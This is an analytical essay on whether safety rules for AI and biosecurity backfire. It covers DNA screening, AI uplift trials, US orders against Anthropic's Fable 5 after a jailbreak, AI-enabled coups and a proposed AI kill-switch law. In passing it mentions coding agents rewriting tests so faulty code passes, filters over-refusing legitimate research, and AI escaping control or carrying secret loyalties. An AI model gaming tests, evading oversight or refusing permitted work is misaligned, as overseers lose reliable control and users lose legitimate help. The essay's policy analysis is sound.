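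Anthropic would instead require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and accepts that this would need China's participation to be effective. The letter's signatories also favour rigorous evaluation, but want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". A regulator can have a closed model withdrawn after harm has been demonstrated, but by then it is too late to withdraw a model with open weights.

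Measuring a model's added risk before release would settle much of this dispute. Researchers could randomly give some participants the best tools already available and others the new model with its safeguards removed, then compare how well the two groups do on harmless tasks that need the same skills as an attack. A second trial would measure how much the new model helps people defend a system. If the model added little to attackers' success, the case for withholding its weights would be weak, however capable it was. If it helped attackers far more than defenders, the developer could withhold the weights and repeat the trials as other tools improved.

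## Can rules against engineered pandemics weaken the defence against them?

Trials like these matter most in biology, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. An answer about how a virus enters cells could help one person design a treatment and another make the virus more dangerous. Rules that keep such knowledge from attackers may also slow the people who develop vaccines and tests. The rules backfire if that delay causes more deaths than the rules prevent.

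### The main measures

| Measure | How it works | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | A general-purpose model declines dangerous biology questions, and filters catch answers that slip through | Voluntary |
| Verified access | Vetted researchers get a model with fewer restrictions | Voluntary, and only some companies offer it |
| Data exclusion | Developers leave hazardous data out of training | Voluntary |
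| Limits on biological AI tools | Developers restrict specialised models that design proteins or genomes | Mostly voluntary |
| DNA screening | Suppliers check who is ordering DNA and whether the sequence is dangerous | Becoming compulsory for federally funded US researchers, voluntary for other US buyers |

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the American state laws on frontier models tell a developer which biology questions its model must refuse.

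DNA screening has gone furthest towards becoming law. Companies make DNA to order, and laboratories can buy benchtop machines that print it. In 2009, leading suppliers formed a consortium and agreed on a common screening method, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The US government made screening a condition of its life-science funding in 2024, then ordered a revision in May 2025, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

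The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Once the policy takes full effect in October 2027, researchers with federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen all but the shortest orders, report suspicious ones and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who violates the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Privately funded buyers are exempt, though bills in both houses of Congress would cover them.

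### How much AI helps

The largest public trial of AI help in a real laboratory found little effect. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves the skills for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using one that isn't known to cause disease (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

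So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often suggested the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

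AI helped far more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, the study had 57 participants, and everyone knew who had AI.

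The two results are compatible, because knowing what to do in a laboratory is different from being able to do it. Both studies used models from 2025, and the best models of December 2026 are much stronger, so they probably help more. Test scores alone are not a reliable guide to how much more, since the 2025 models also did very well on written tests. Neither study measured how much AI helps trained biologists, who include both the most capable potential attackers and the people who make vaccines.

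### Which abilities worry experts

GovAI, an AI policy institute, worked on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The study asked 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 forecasters with strong records which AI abilities would make a human-caused epidemic more likely. They estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000.

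The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. This doesn't mean that the risk has risen fivefold, because the experts made these forecasts before Hong and colleagues reported how little such models helped novices in a laboratory. Some might now think that a high test score matters less.

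The experts also considered a more direct danger, in which AI lets half of non-experts make a live influenza virus. They put the yearly risk in that case at 1.25%. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if companies kept the weights of frontier models private and stopped users from getting round the safeguards, and if major economies required DNA screening. The first condition doesn't hold in 2026, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Safeguards on closed models alone would probably reduce the risk by less than the experts forecast.

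Luca Righetti's 2025 report, which GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) summarises, estimates the danger from a single attacker. Righetti supposes that AI lets an extra 10% of people with science degrees make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding an expected 12,000 deaths a year. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI helps that many more people succeed, but their trial was too small to rule it out. At the top of their 95% range, people with AI would complete the core tasks about 2.6 times as often as those without it, or about 17% of the time instead of 6.6%.

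### When delay outweighs protection

Rules against engineered pandemics can also make natural ones worse, because the same laboratories respond to both. Let $p$ be the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic without the rules, $r$ the chance with them, and $n$ the chance of a natural one. If the rules slow vaccines and tests enough to make every epidemic deadlier by a fraction $d$, total deaths rise when

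$$(r+n)(1+d) > p+n, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad d > \frac{p-r}{r+n}.$$

Suppose the rules cut the yearly risk of an engineered epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%, as in the experts' forecast, and that natural epidemics come four times a century, slightly less often than influenza and coronavirus pandemics have since 1918. If engineered and natural epidemics are equally deadly, the rules backfire only if they make each epidemic more than 19% deadlier. If engineered epidemics kill ten times as many people as natural ones, the rules backfire only if they more than double the death toll of each epidemic.

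A rule that achieves little can do much less harm before it backfires. If it cuts the risk only from 0.5% to 0.4%, it backfires when it makes epidemics just over 2% deadlier. So the rules to worry about are those that burden researchers heavily but stop few attackers.

### Refusals and restricted tools

A model usually sees only the question, and attackers are rare. Suppose that one in 100,000 questions about dangerous viruses comes from an attacker, and that a filter blocks 95% of attackers' questions and 1% of everyone else's. The filter would block about 1,000 legitimate questions for each malicious one. That may be worthwhile if a blocked researcher loses ten minutes, but not if the researcher is trying to identify a new disease. Hugging Face engineers switched to open models when their questions about a cyberattack were blocked, but a hospital laboratory might not have one ready.

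The safeguards may also be weaker than they look. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite them. Few participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released under stricter safety rules during the study, so the figure is weak evidence about newer safeguards. A useful trial would randomly assign vaccine researchers to the restricted or unrestricted version of a model and measure how much longer the work took with the restrictions.

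Verified access would prevent much of the harm caused by refusals, provided that researchers could get approval before an outbreak. A small clinic in a poor country may find it much harder than a famous university to prove its credentials, even though the clinic could be the first to see a new disease.

Leaving data out of training is a blunter measure, because a company can't restore the missing knowledge for a researcher it trusts. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants. This made the model less useful both for designing some weapons and for studying those viruses. The measure makes most sense for open-weight models, which have few other safeguards.

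Other safeguards needn't restrict what researchers can do. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without spoiling their function. DNA suppliers could use the mark to check where a design came from, but they couldn't trace designs from tools that don't add it.

### What security rules did to anthrax and Ebola research

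The best measurements of how biosecurity rules affect research concern the US "select agent" rules, which cover a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The rules began after a man with white-supremacist ties ordered plague bacteria by post in 1995, when it was legal for him to have them. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress added background checks and stricter security.

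Dias and colleagues (2010) compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the stricter rules. Morse's *Pathogen Security* (2015) gives their figures for papers published per million dollars of funding, including those for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules didn't cover. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

| Subject | Papers per \$1 million before 2002 | Papers per \$1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper | Rise relative to *Klebsiella* |
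|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times | – |

*Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, so the rules can't explain the whole increase. They may not explain all of the rest either. Morse, who helped design the original rules, notes that the study didn't account for changes in the type of research or the rising cost of animal experiments in secure laboratories. Funding also grew quickly after the 2001 attacks, and a field that suddenly gets more money often spends it less efficiently.

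The number of anthrax and Ebola papers rose despite the higher cost, because funding grew so much. Defence research as a whole therefore grew, though the same money would probably have bought more of it under lighter rules. International collaboration fell on anthrax but not on Ebola. There were also claims that some laboratories destroyed their microbe collections to avoid registering them, which would resemble the forest owners cutting their pines. Morse says nobody knows how many collections were lost because of the rules.

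The benefits of the rules are even harder to measure. Laboratories reported no thefts of the listed agents between 2004 and 2010, but thefts might have been just as rare without the rules. Investigators concluded that the 2001 anthrax probably came from a federal laboratory, and background checks offer limited protection against a trusted employee. Yet in one survey, 93.4% of researchers said the government should regulate these agents. They complained mainly about how the rules worked, which suggests officials could have reduced the burden on research without giving up the protection.

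A 2010 order later told officials to single out the most dangerous agents on the list, and they chose 13 for extra security. The new DNA policy could repeat some of the earlier problems. 王 (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers. Drew Endy of Stanford worries that the national standards institute (NIST), which has to verify the screening systems, has little time and no guarantee of funding. If it certifies too few suppliers by October 2027, researchers could face delays unrelated to the danger of their orders.

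### The pause on virus research

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading between mammals. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces the decision to a series of accidents in government laboratories that summer, none of which involved such experiments. The government replaced the pause with case-by-case reviews in December 2017, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

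Scientists disagreed about the pause from the start. One group wanted to limit the creation of potential pandemic viruses until the risks and benefits had been properly assessed. Another argued that the work was essential and that researchers could do it safely. If the experiments would have led to better vaccines, stopping them weakened the defence against pandemics. But an accident in one of them could have started a pandemic, and the pause removed that risk.

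The harm also depends on how useful the halted experiments were. Some vaccine research came close to falling under the pause. *Development of high-yield influenza A virus vaccine viruses* (Ping et al., 2015) notes that its experiments were finished before the pause began, though this doesn't show that the pause delayed any other vaccine. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* quotes a 2013 letter in which 56 scientists said there was little evidence that gain-of-function research helped to evaluate drugs. Officials could also exempt research that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security, but useful work that could wait didn't qualify.

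The pause can't count as an example of backfire without an estimate of how much the halted projects would have contributed to vaccines or treatments. It does show that temporary limits can last, as did an earlier voluntary halt by influenza researchers, which was planned for 60 days in 2012 and lasted a year.

Epstein describes a narrower rule that would do less harm to vaccine research. Under a 2013 policy, the government could fund experiments to make certain bird flu viruses more transmissible only if a similar virus could arise naturally. Creating a virus that could not arise naturally adds a danger, and learning to fight it brings little benefit. Epstein criticises the 2024 policy on pandemic research for leaving this condition out.

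### Orders that go elsewhere

DNA screening could send customers to suppliers that don't screen. NTI argues that companies with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and the policy's preamble says that responsible firms have had to compete with those that skip safeguards. The policy is a month old, so nobody has measured whether it shifts orders to suppliers that don't screen.

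Legitimate customers don't become more dangerous when they change suppliers, and an attacker who would have avoided screening anyway gains nothing new. The policy would backfire if the extra business kept careless suppliers open, or if companies that now voluntarily screen everybody cut back to screening only the customers the policy covers. NTI notes that nothing requires a supplier to screen its private customers. Cutting back would replace a higher voluntary standard with the official minimum, as in the game with weak safety rules.

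A law covering every supplier in the American market would close most of this gap at home. The policy also has limited reach abroad, and benchtop machines that laboratories already own remain a concern, according to Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 also quotes. Imports are hard to police too. *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026) warns that American border agents have no standard way to identify suspicious biological material. But *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep selling to Americans. In that case the policy would spread safeguards to other countries instead of driving orders there.

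### Warnings that spread the idea

On 15 April 1999, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote to a colleague about biological and chemical weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa\`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces part of the message, in which he said al-Qaeda had noticed such weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by often worrying in public about how easy they were to make. The group started a small weapons programme the next month.

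This is unusually direct evidence that a public warning can be an information hazard. One possible source of the warning was William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington. But George Tenet, a former CIA director, said that al-Qaeda became interested in such weapons after a Japanese cult released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. If Tenet is right, al-Qaeda might have started its programme even without the American warnings.

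The programme never produced a weapon. Its first scientist couldn't obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and the invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 disrupted a second attempt. Warnings about these weapons may also have led governments to protect laboratories and prepare for attacks. The message therefore shows that warnings can attract attackers, but not that these warnings did more harm than good. It also suggests that exaggerating how easy an attack would be is a bad idea, since this makes the weapon more attractive without helping anyone defend against it.

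People who study AI and biology face the same difficulty, because a test that shows where a model helps most could guide both the company fixing it and someone trying to misuse it. Researchers can publish the overall result and give the sensitive details only to developers and officials, but outsiders then have less evidence to check a company's claims.

Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of DNA suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, without making it easy to find the ones that don't. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) calls this "strategic ambiguity". Publishing every supplier's test results would put pressure on careless companies but also point attackers towards them. Regulators could instead give failing companies their results privately, with a deadline to improve.

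Experts don't always agree on what is too dangerous to publish. In late 2011 a US advisory board recommended that two journals leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. In March 2012 the board supported full publication of revised versions, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. One argument for publishing was that other scientists could use the findings to prepare for a natural pandemic.

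### What biosecurity experts support

DNA screening has the broadest support. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials called for a compulsory system in a letter in June. Hopkins describes support from both American parties and the industry, but also a risk that companies could shape the rules to suit themselves. Major American DNA companies have endorsed a law covering the whole market, which would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping checks. Monrad and colleagues want buying DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers, so even strong supporters of screening would consider a slow system a failure.

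Experts agree much less about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, about how much detail to publish, and about restricting AI, partly because nobody knows how much harm the best models could enable. About 25 experts discussed this uncertainty at a 2025 workshop, and RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* says it makes defences harder to develop. Someone who expects AI to give many novices the skills to make a virus will accept more blocked questions than someone who thinks laboratory skill will remain the main obstacle.

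Some experts want defence to get more attention. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI's ability to improve biosecurity deserves at least as much attention as its dangers. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers early detection and emergency response as well as prevention. Gronvall supports screening but calls it one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or engineered.

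## Can powers created for AI safety be misused or concentrate power?

Screening rules leave DNA suppliers to decide who may buy a dangerous sequence. In 2026 the US government began to make similar decisions about whole AI models. It used national security powers against Anthropic twice, in March because the company's limits on its AI were too strict for the military, and in June because officials thought its safeguards were too weak. Congress didn't create either power for AI safety, but these cases are the best evidence so far of how officials might use one created for that purpose.

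### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for finding and fixing software flaws. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

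The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 didn't explain the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get round the model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code. If those tests are right, the order kept almost nothing from attackers, though Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

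The order also cut off people using Mythos 5 for defence, although the reported jailbreak was of Fable 5. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised to give officials earlier access to future models and to provide computing power for joint research.

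### The government's account

Officials say they tried persuasion first. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, who had been President Trump's AI adviser, said the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order when he refused. A White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP. A source at Anthropic described the day differently, though the accounts could both be true. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat.

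Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call, S&P Global reported. Officials haven't published that evaluation. They may also have had a second motive. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected the order to fears that China would get hold of Mythos. That would explain why the order covered only foreigners, even though a jailbreak is just as dangerous in the hands of an American criminal.

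Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was legal. The Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs an export licence, and the requirement takes effect at once. An analysis in Lawfare called this at least a facially plausible basis for the order. An essay in the Harvard Law Review questioned it, because the order covered the models themselves, while people who use a model over the internet receive only its answers. Just Security noted that the government had published neither the order nor its legal basis, so outsiders had to guess which law it had used.

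Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two free-market critics of AI regulation, warned that unexplained orders would make companies hold back new models, according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. People who want slower development might welcome the delay, but the order could also discourage companies from sharing the flaws they find. Amazon's researchers found a flaw, and within days a partner's main product was offline. The next company to find one might keep quiet to protect a partner or exaggerate it to hurt a competitor, though nobody has yet documented either.

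The order shows that officials could take a widely used model off the market within hours without publicly explaining why. It is weak evidence that they wanted control for themselves, because they lifted it after 18 days. But they did obtain new commitments from Anthropic, and every other developer now knows that they could face a similar order.

### The supply-chain label

The earlier dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Defense Department asked Anthropic to let it use the company's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he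 would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The government formally applied the label in early March. It had previously used the label only for companies from adversary nations, such as China's Huawei, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026).

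Hegseth had relied on two laws, so the case went to two courts, which disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, writing that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". The official justification was a four-page memo, mostly about the danger that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, but the government later accepted that the company lacked the access to do this. Lin also noted that officials had called Anthropic a threat within days of proposing to treat it as essential to national security, and had kept negotiating with it afterwards.

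In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under the second law. The majority thought Hegseth could reasonably worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The law defines a supply-chain risk with verbs such as "sabotage" and "manipulate", which the majority decided didn't require bad intent. The dissenting judge thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority's reading allows an openly negotiated contract term to count as a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Samuel Morse thinks a rehearing is likely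 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026).

This is stronger evidence of misuse than the June order, because a judge examined the government's records and found retaliation, though another court has since rejected that charge. It also bears more directly on the concentration of power. Weapons that need no soldiers and surveillance that needs few officials are close to what someone would want in order to seize control of a country. Anthropic's refusal was one obstacle to building them with Claude, and the label made refusing very expensive. The government says that it asked only for lawful uses and that a private company shouldn't decide such things.

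### Why safety measures need dangerous powers

There is also a more general argument that even powers designed for AI safety are open to abuse. To stop people misusing a model, somebody has to watch what they ask it. Enforcing a limit on training requires knowing where the chips are and being able to switch them off. To keep a dangerous model from thieves, its developer has to restrict it to a few insiders and keep its abilities secret. A group planning to seize power would want all of these powers so that it could watch its opponents, hide its own plans, and have sole control of the strongest AI.

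Some of this monitoring already exists. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so it could investigate jailbreaks. If an official demanded those records, they could show which customers were journalists working on a leak.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because safety measures differ a lot in how much power they give away. An inspector learns a great deal about citizens by reading their conversations but almost nothing by counting chips in a data centre. Requiring a company to publish its test results gives officials hardly any new control. The argument is therefore a reason to look for the least intrusive measure that works, and it applies most strongly to proposals that centralise everything.

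### One project or several

The most centralised proposal would merge a country's leading AI companies into a single government-controlled project. Its supporters expect this to end the race between those companies and better protect their models from theft. A single project could also slow down at a critical moment without a domestic rival overtaking it.

Hadshar and colleagues examined these claims in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and tentatively opposed merging the projects. (AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) They thought a single project would probably reduce racing between Western companies, but China might respond by racing harder. The project might have better security, but would also be a more tempting target for spies. They were more confident that merging would concentrate power, because several companies can check each other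 and customers can switch between them.

Whether merging competing AI companies would reduce risk overall could depend on how China responds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the separate companies carry a 10% risk of catastrophe from misalignment and a 2% risk that somebody seizes power. Merging them cuts the misalignment risk to 6% but raises the risk of a power grab to 5%, so the sum falls from 12% to 11%. If China's reaction then adds two percentage points to the misalignment risk, the sum rises to 13%, and the merger has made things worse. Nobody can estimate these risks well enough to know which case would apply.

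An international project would spread control among its members, provided that none of them could run the models alone. That is difficult to arrange because the data centres have to be in some country's territory, and the host government could seize them. Splitting the hardware between several countries would help, though it would slow the work somewhat. A project that included every leading country would end the race between them, but it would also leave nobody outside strong enough to resist it.

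### AI-assisted coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways that advanced AI could let someone seize power without the help a coup normally needs. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Someone at a developer could build a secret loyalty into a model that the army or government then adopts. Or a small group could keep the best AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone else can.

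A coup is easier if AI can replace some of the people it needs. If a coup needs ten commanders to cooperate, and each independently has a 50% chance of doing so, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If AI can do the work of eight of them, it succeeds one time in four. The first figure is too low because real commanders watch each other and tend to join the side that seems to be winning, but needing fewer people still helps the plotters.

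Safety policy can both raise and lower this risk. Reserving a powerful model for vetted users creates the exclusive access that the third route depends on, and heavy secrecy makes a hidden loyalty harder to discover. But security against thieves also makes it harder for an insider to tamper with a model, and methods for finding hidden aims in an AI system should work whether the aim arose by accident or somebody put it there. No coup of this kind has happened, so the argument rests on the history of ordinary coups and on guesses about what AI will be able to do.

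### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would create an emergency power specifically for AI. These are its main terms, taken from the sponsors' text of 13 July.

| | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Companies | Those with at least \$500 million in revenue the previous year from AI systems that each took over \$100 million of computing to develop |
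| Standing duties | Keep the ability to cut off users and shut the system down; report incidents within 15 days |
| Trigger for an order | An incident outside testing in which an AI system causes ten deaths or \$100 million of damage through unintended conduct, hides from monitoring, or escapes control, or in which something interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction |
| Who gives the order | The secretary of homeland security, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
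| Appeal | To the secretary within 48 hours, or to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days |
| Fine for disobeying | Up to \$20 million a day |
| Expiry | None |

The first two triggers are fairly concrete, but escaping control is not. The bill defines it as pursuing a goal that the developer or operator didn't intend, with no minimum level of harm. Coding agents sometimes rewrite a test so that their faulty program passes, which would qualify under a literal reading. The secretary could therefore find grounds to act against almost any frontier model. A court might read the definition more narrowly, since the bill's examples involve serious matters such as critical infrastructure, and any order has to be proportionate to the incident. The secretary would also update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, and so could extend the power.

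An appeal to the secretary doesn't suspend the order, and if the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the appeal fails. The secretary must report each order to Congress, but nothing requires a public explanation.

The bill clearly adds some risk of misuse compared with having no emergency power, but it looks better than what happened in June, because an order would need a defined incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress. A jailbreak that had hurt nobody probably wouldn't meet the definition. But the bill leaves export controls as they are, so officials who couldn't satisfy its conditions could still send another letter like June's. It would replace improvised orders only if Congress also restricted the older powers.

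Attackers could also target a shutdown switch. If hospitals and power companies come to depend on a model, anyone who gains access to its switch can disrupt all of them at once. The bill directs officials to consider the danger to critical infrastructure when they write the rules, and lists switching to a backup system as one option.

### The case for public powers

Refusing to create such powers leaves decisions about the most capable AI with the heads of a few companies, whom voters can't remove. Joel Thayer made this case against Anthropic in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He agreed with Judge Lin that invoking national security can't end judicial review, but argued that a company embedded in military systems can't expect "a private veto over lawful operations". Company leaders could also attempt a coup, and a government that couldn't inspect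 or stop them would struggle to prevent it.

Democracies also have long experience with dangerous powers, such as keeping nuclear weapons, running intelligence agencies and confining people during an epidemic. Elections, courts and a free press have mostly stopped leaders from using these powers for personal rule. Anthropic objected to the June order but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Its support is notable because the order applied to it, although a large developer also benefits from predictable rules and might hope to influence them.

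The weak point in this comparison is that the older checks depended partly on people who could refuse an order or leak a secret. If AI does their work, the same laws will offer less protection. How much this matters depends on how healthy democracies will be, and forecasters disagree about that.

Congress could settle part of the Pentagon dispute by writing limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance into law. Elected representatives would then set the terms, and a company that refused to go beyond those limits would be enforcing the law instead of its own preferences.

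### Checks on emergency powers

The simplest check is to require officials to give reasons. If the June letter had described the jailbreak, Anthropic could have shown officials its comparison with other models that evening, and they could have explained what they thought it missed. Some evidence will be secret, but a judge with a security clearance can read it. The law could also require officials to show, for instance, that a model adds a serious danger beyond that posed by models that remain available.

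Court review does little to check these powers unless it is fast. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the supply-chain label while it considered the case, and ruled 200 days after Anthropic filed. Export controls are even harder to challenge, because Congress has exempted most of these decisions from ordinary court review. American surveillance law offers a better model. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve surveillance immediately but must apply to a special court within seven days. However, that court has approved the great majority of applications, and fast review does little good if judges simply defer to officials.

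A time limit would end an order automatically unless someone renewed it, so its effect depends largely on who can do that. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later, because presidents can renew it themselves each year. An order that lapsed after 14 days unless a judge extended it would be much harder to keep in force. Such a limit would have made little difference in June, when the whole episode lasted 18 days, but it would matter for an order that officials had no particular reason to lift.

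Splitting a power between two bodies makes it harder to abuse, but also harder to use in a real emergency. Suppose each body would approve 90% of justified orders and 20% of abusive ones. If both must agree and they decide independently, 4% of abusive orders and 81% of justified ones get through. One way to reduce this drawback is to let a single official act for the first few days and require a second body's agreement to continue. These safeguards don't work if both bodies answer to the same person. Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security must consult two other officials, but neither can block an order, and the president can fire all three.

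The other checks restrain officials who control AI companies, but not officials who use AI themselves. Davidson and colleagues would require AI systems in government and the military to obey the law and not be loyal to any individual, with independent experts checking for secret loyalties. They also want several groups to have access to the most powerful capabilities, so that nobody has sole access. Legislators and courts could then examine what the executive was doing, using AI as good as its own.

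The rule about obeying the law is the hardest of these to write. A military AI that refuses illegal orders would restore something like the check that human soldiers provide, but it might mistakenly refuse a lawful order during a battle, which is close to what worried the appeals court in September. Testers could measure how often that happens by, for example, giving a system thousands of simulated orders whose legality military lawyers had already agreed on. An army could reasonably accept a system that sent doubtful cases to a human officer, but it would be less willing to accept one that stopped.

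## Can AI companies' own safety policies and safety campaigning make things worse?

For now, AI companies mostly decide for themselves when a model is too dangerous to train or release. A company's promise to hold back can backfire if people rely on it and the company then drops it, or if the company keeps it and a less careful rival takes the lead. People who work on AI safety or campaign for it can also do harm by speeding up AI development or by provoking opposition to the rules they want.

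### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model reached a certain level of ability, for example in biology. Anthropic wrote that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer.

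To meet the promise, Anthropic built filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons, and activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. In the same month it loosened the matching security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state, according to Anthropic's list of revisions (2026).

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials ended after stronger models had come out. Second, governments had been slower to act than Anthropic had hoped. Third, a single company might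 not be able to provide some of the safeguards planned for later models. A RAND report had called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

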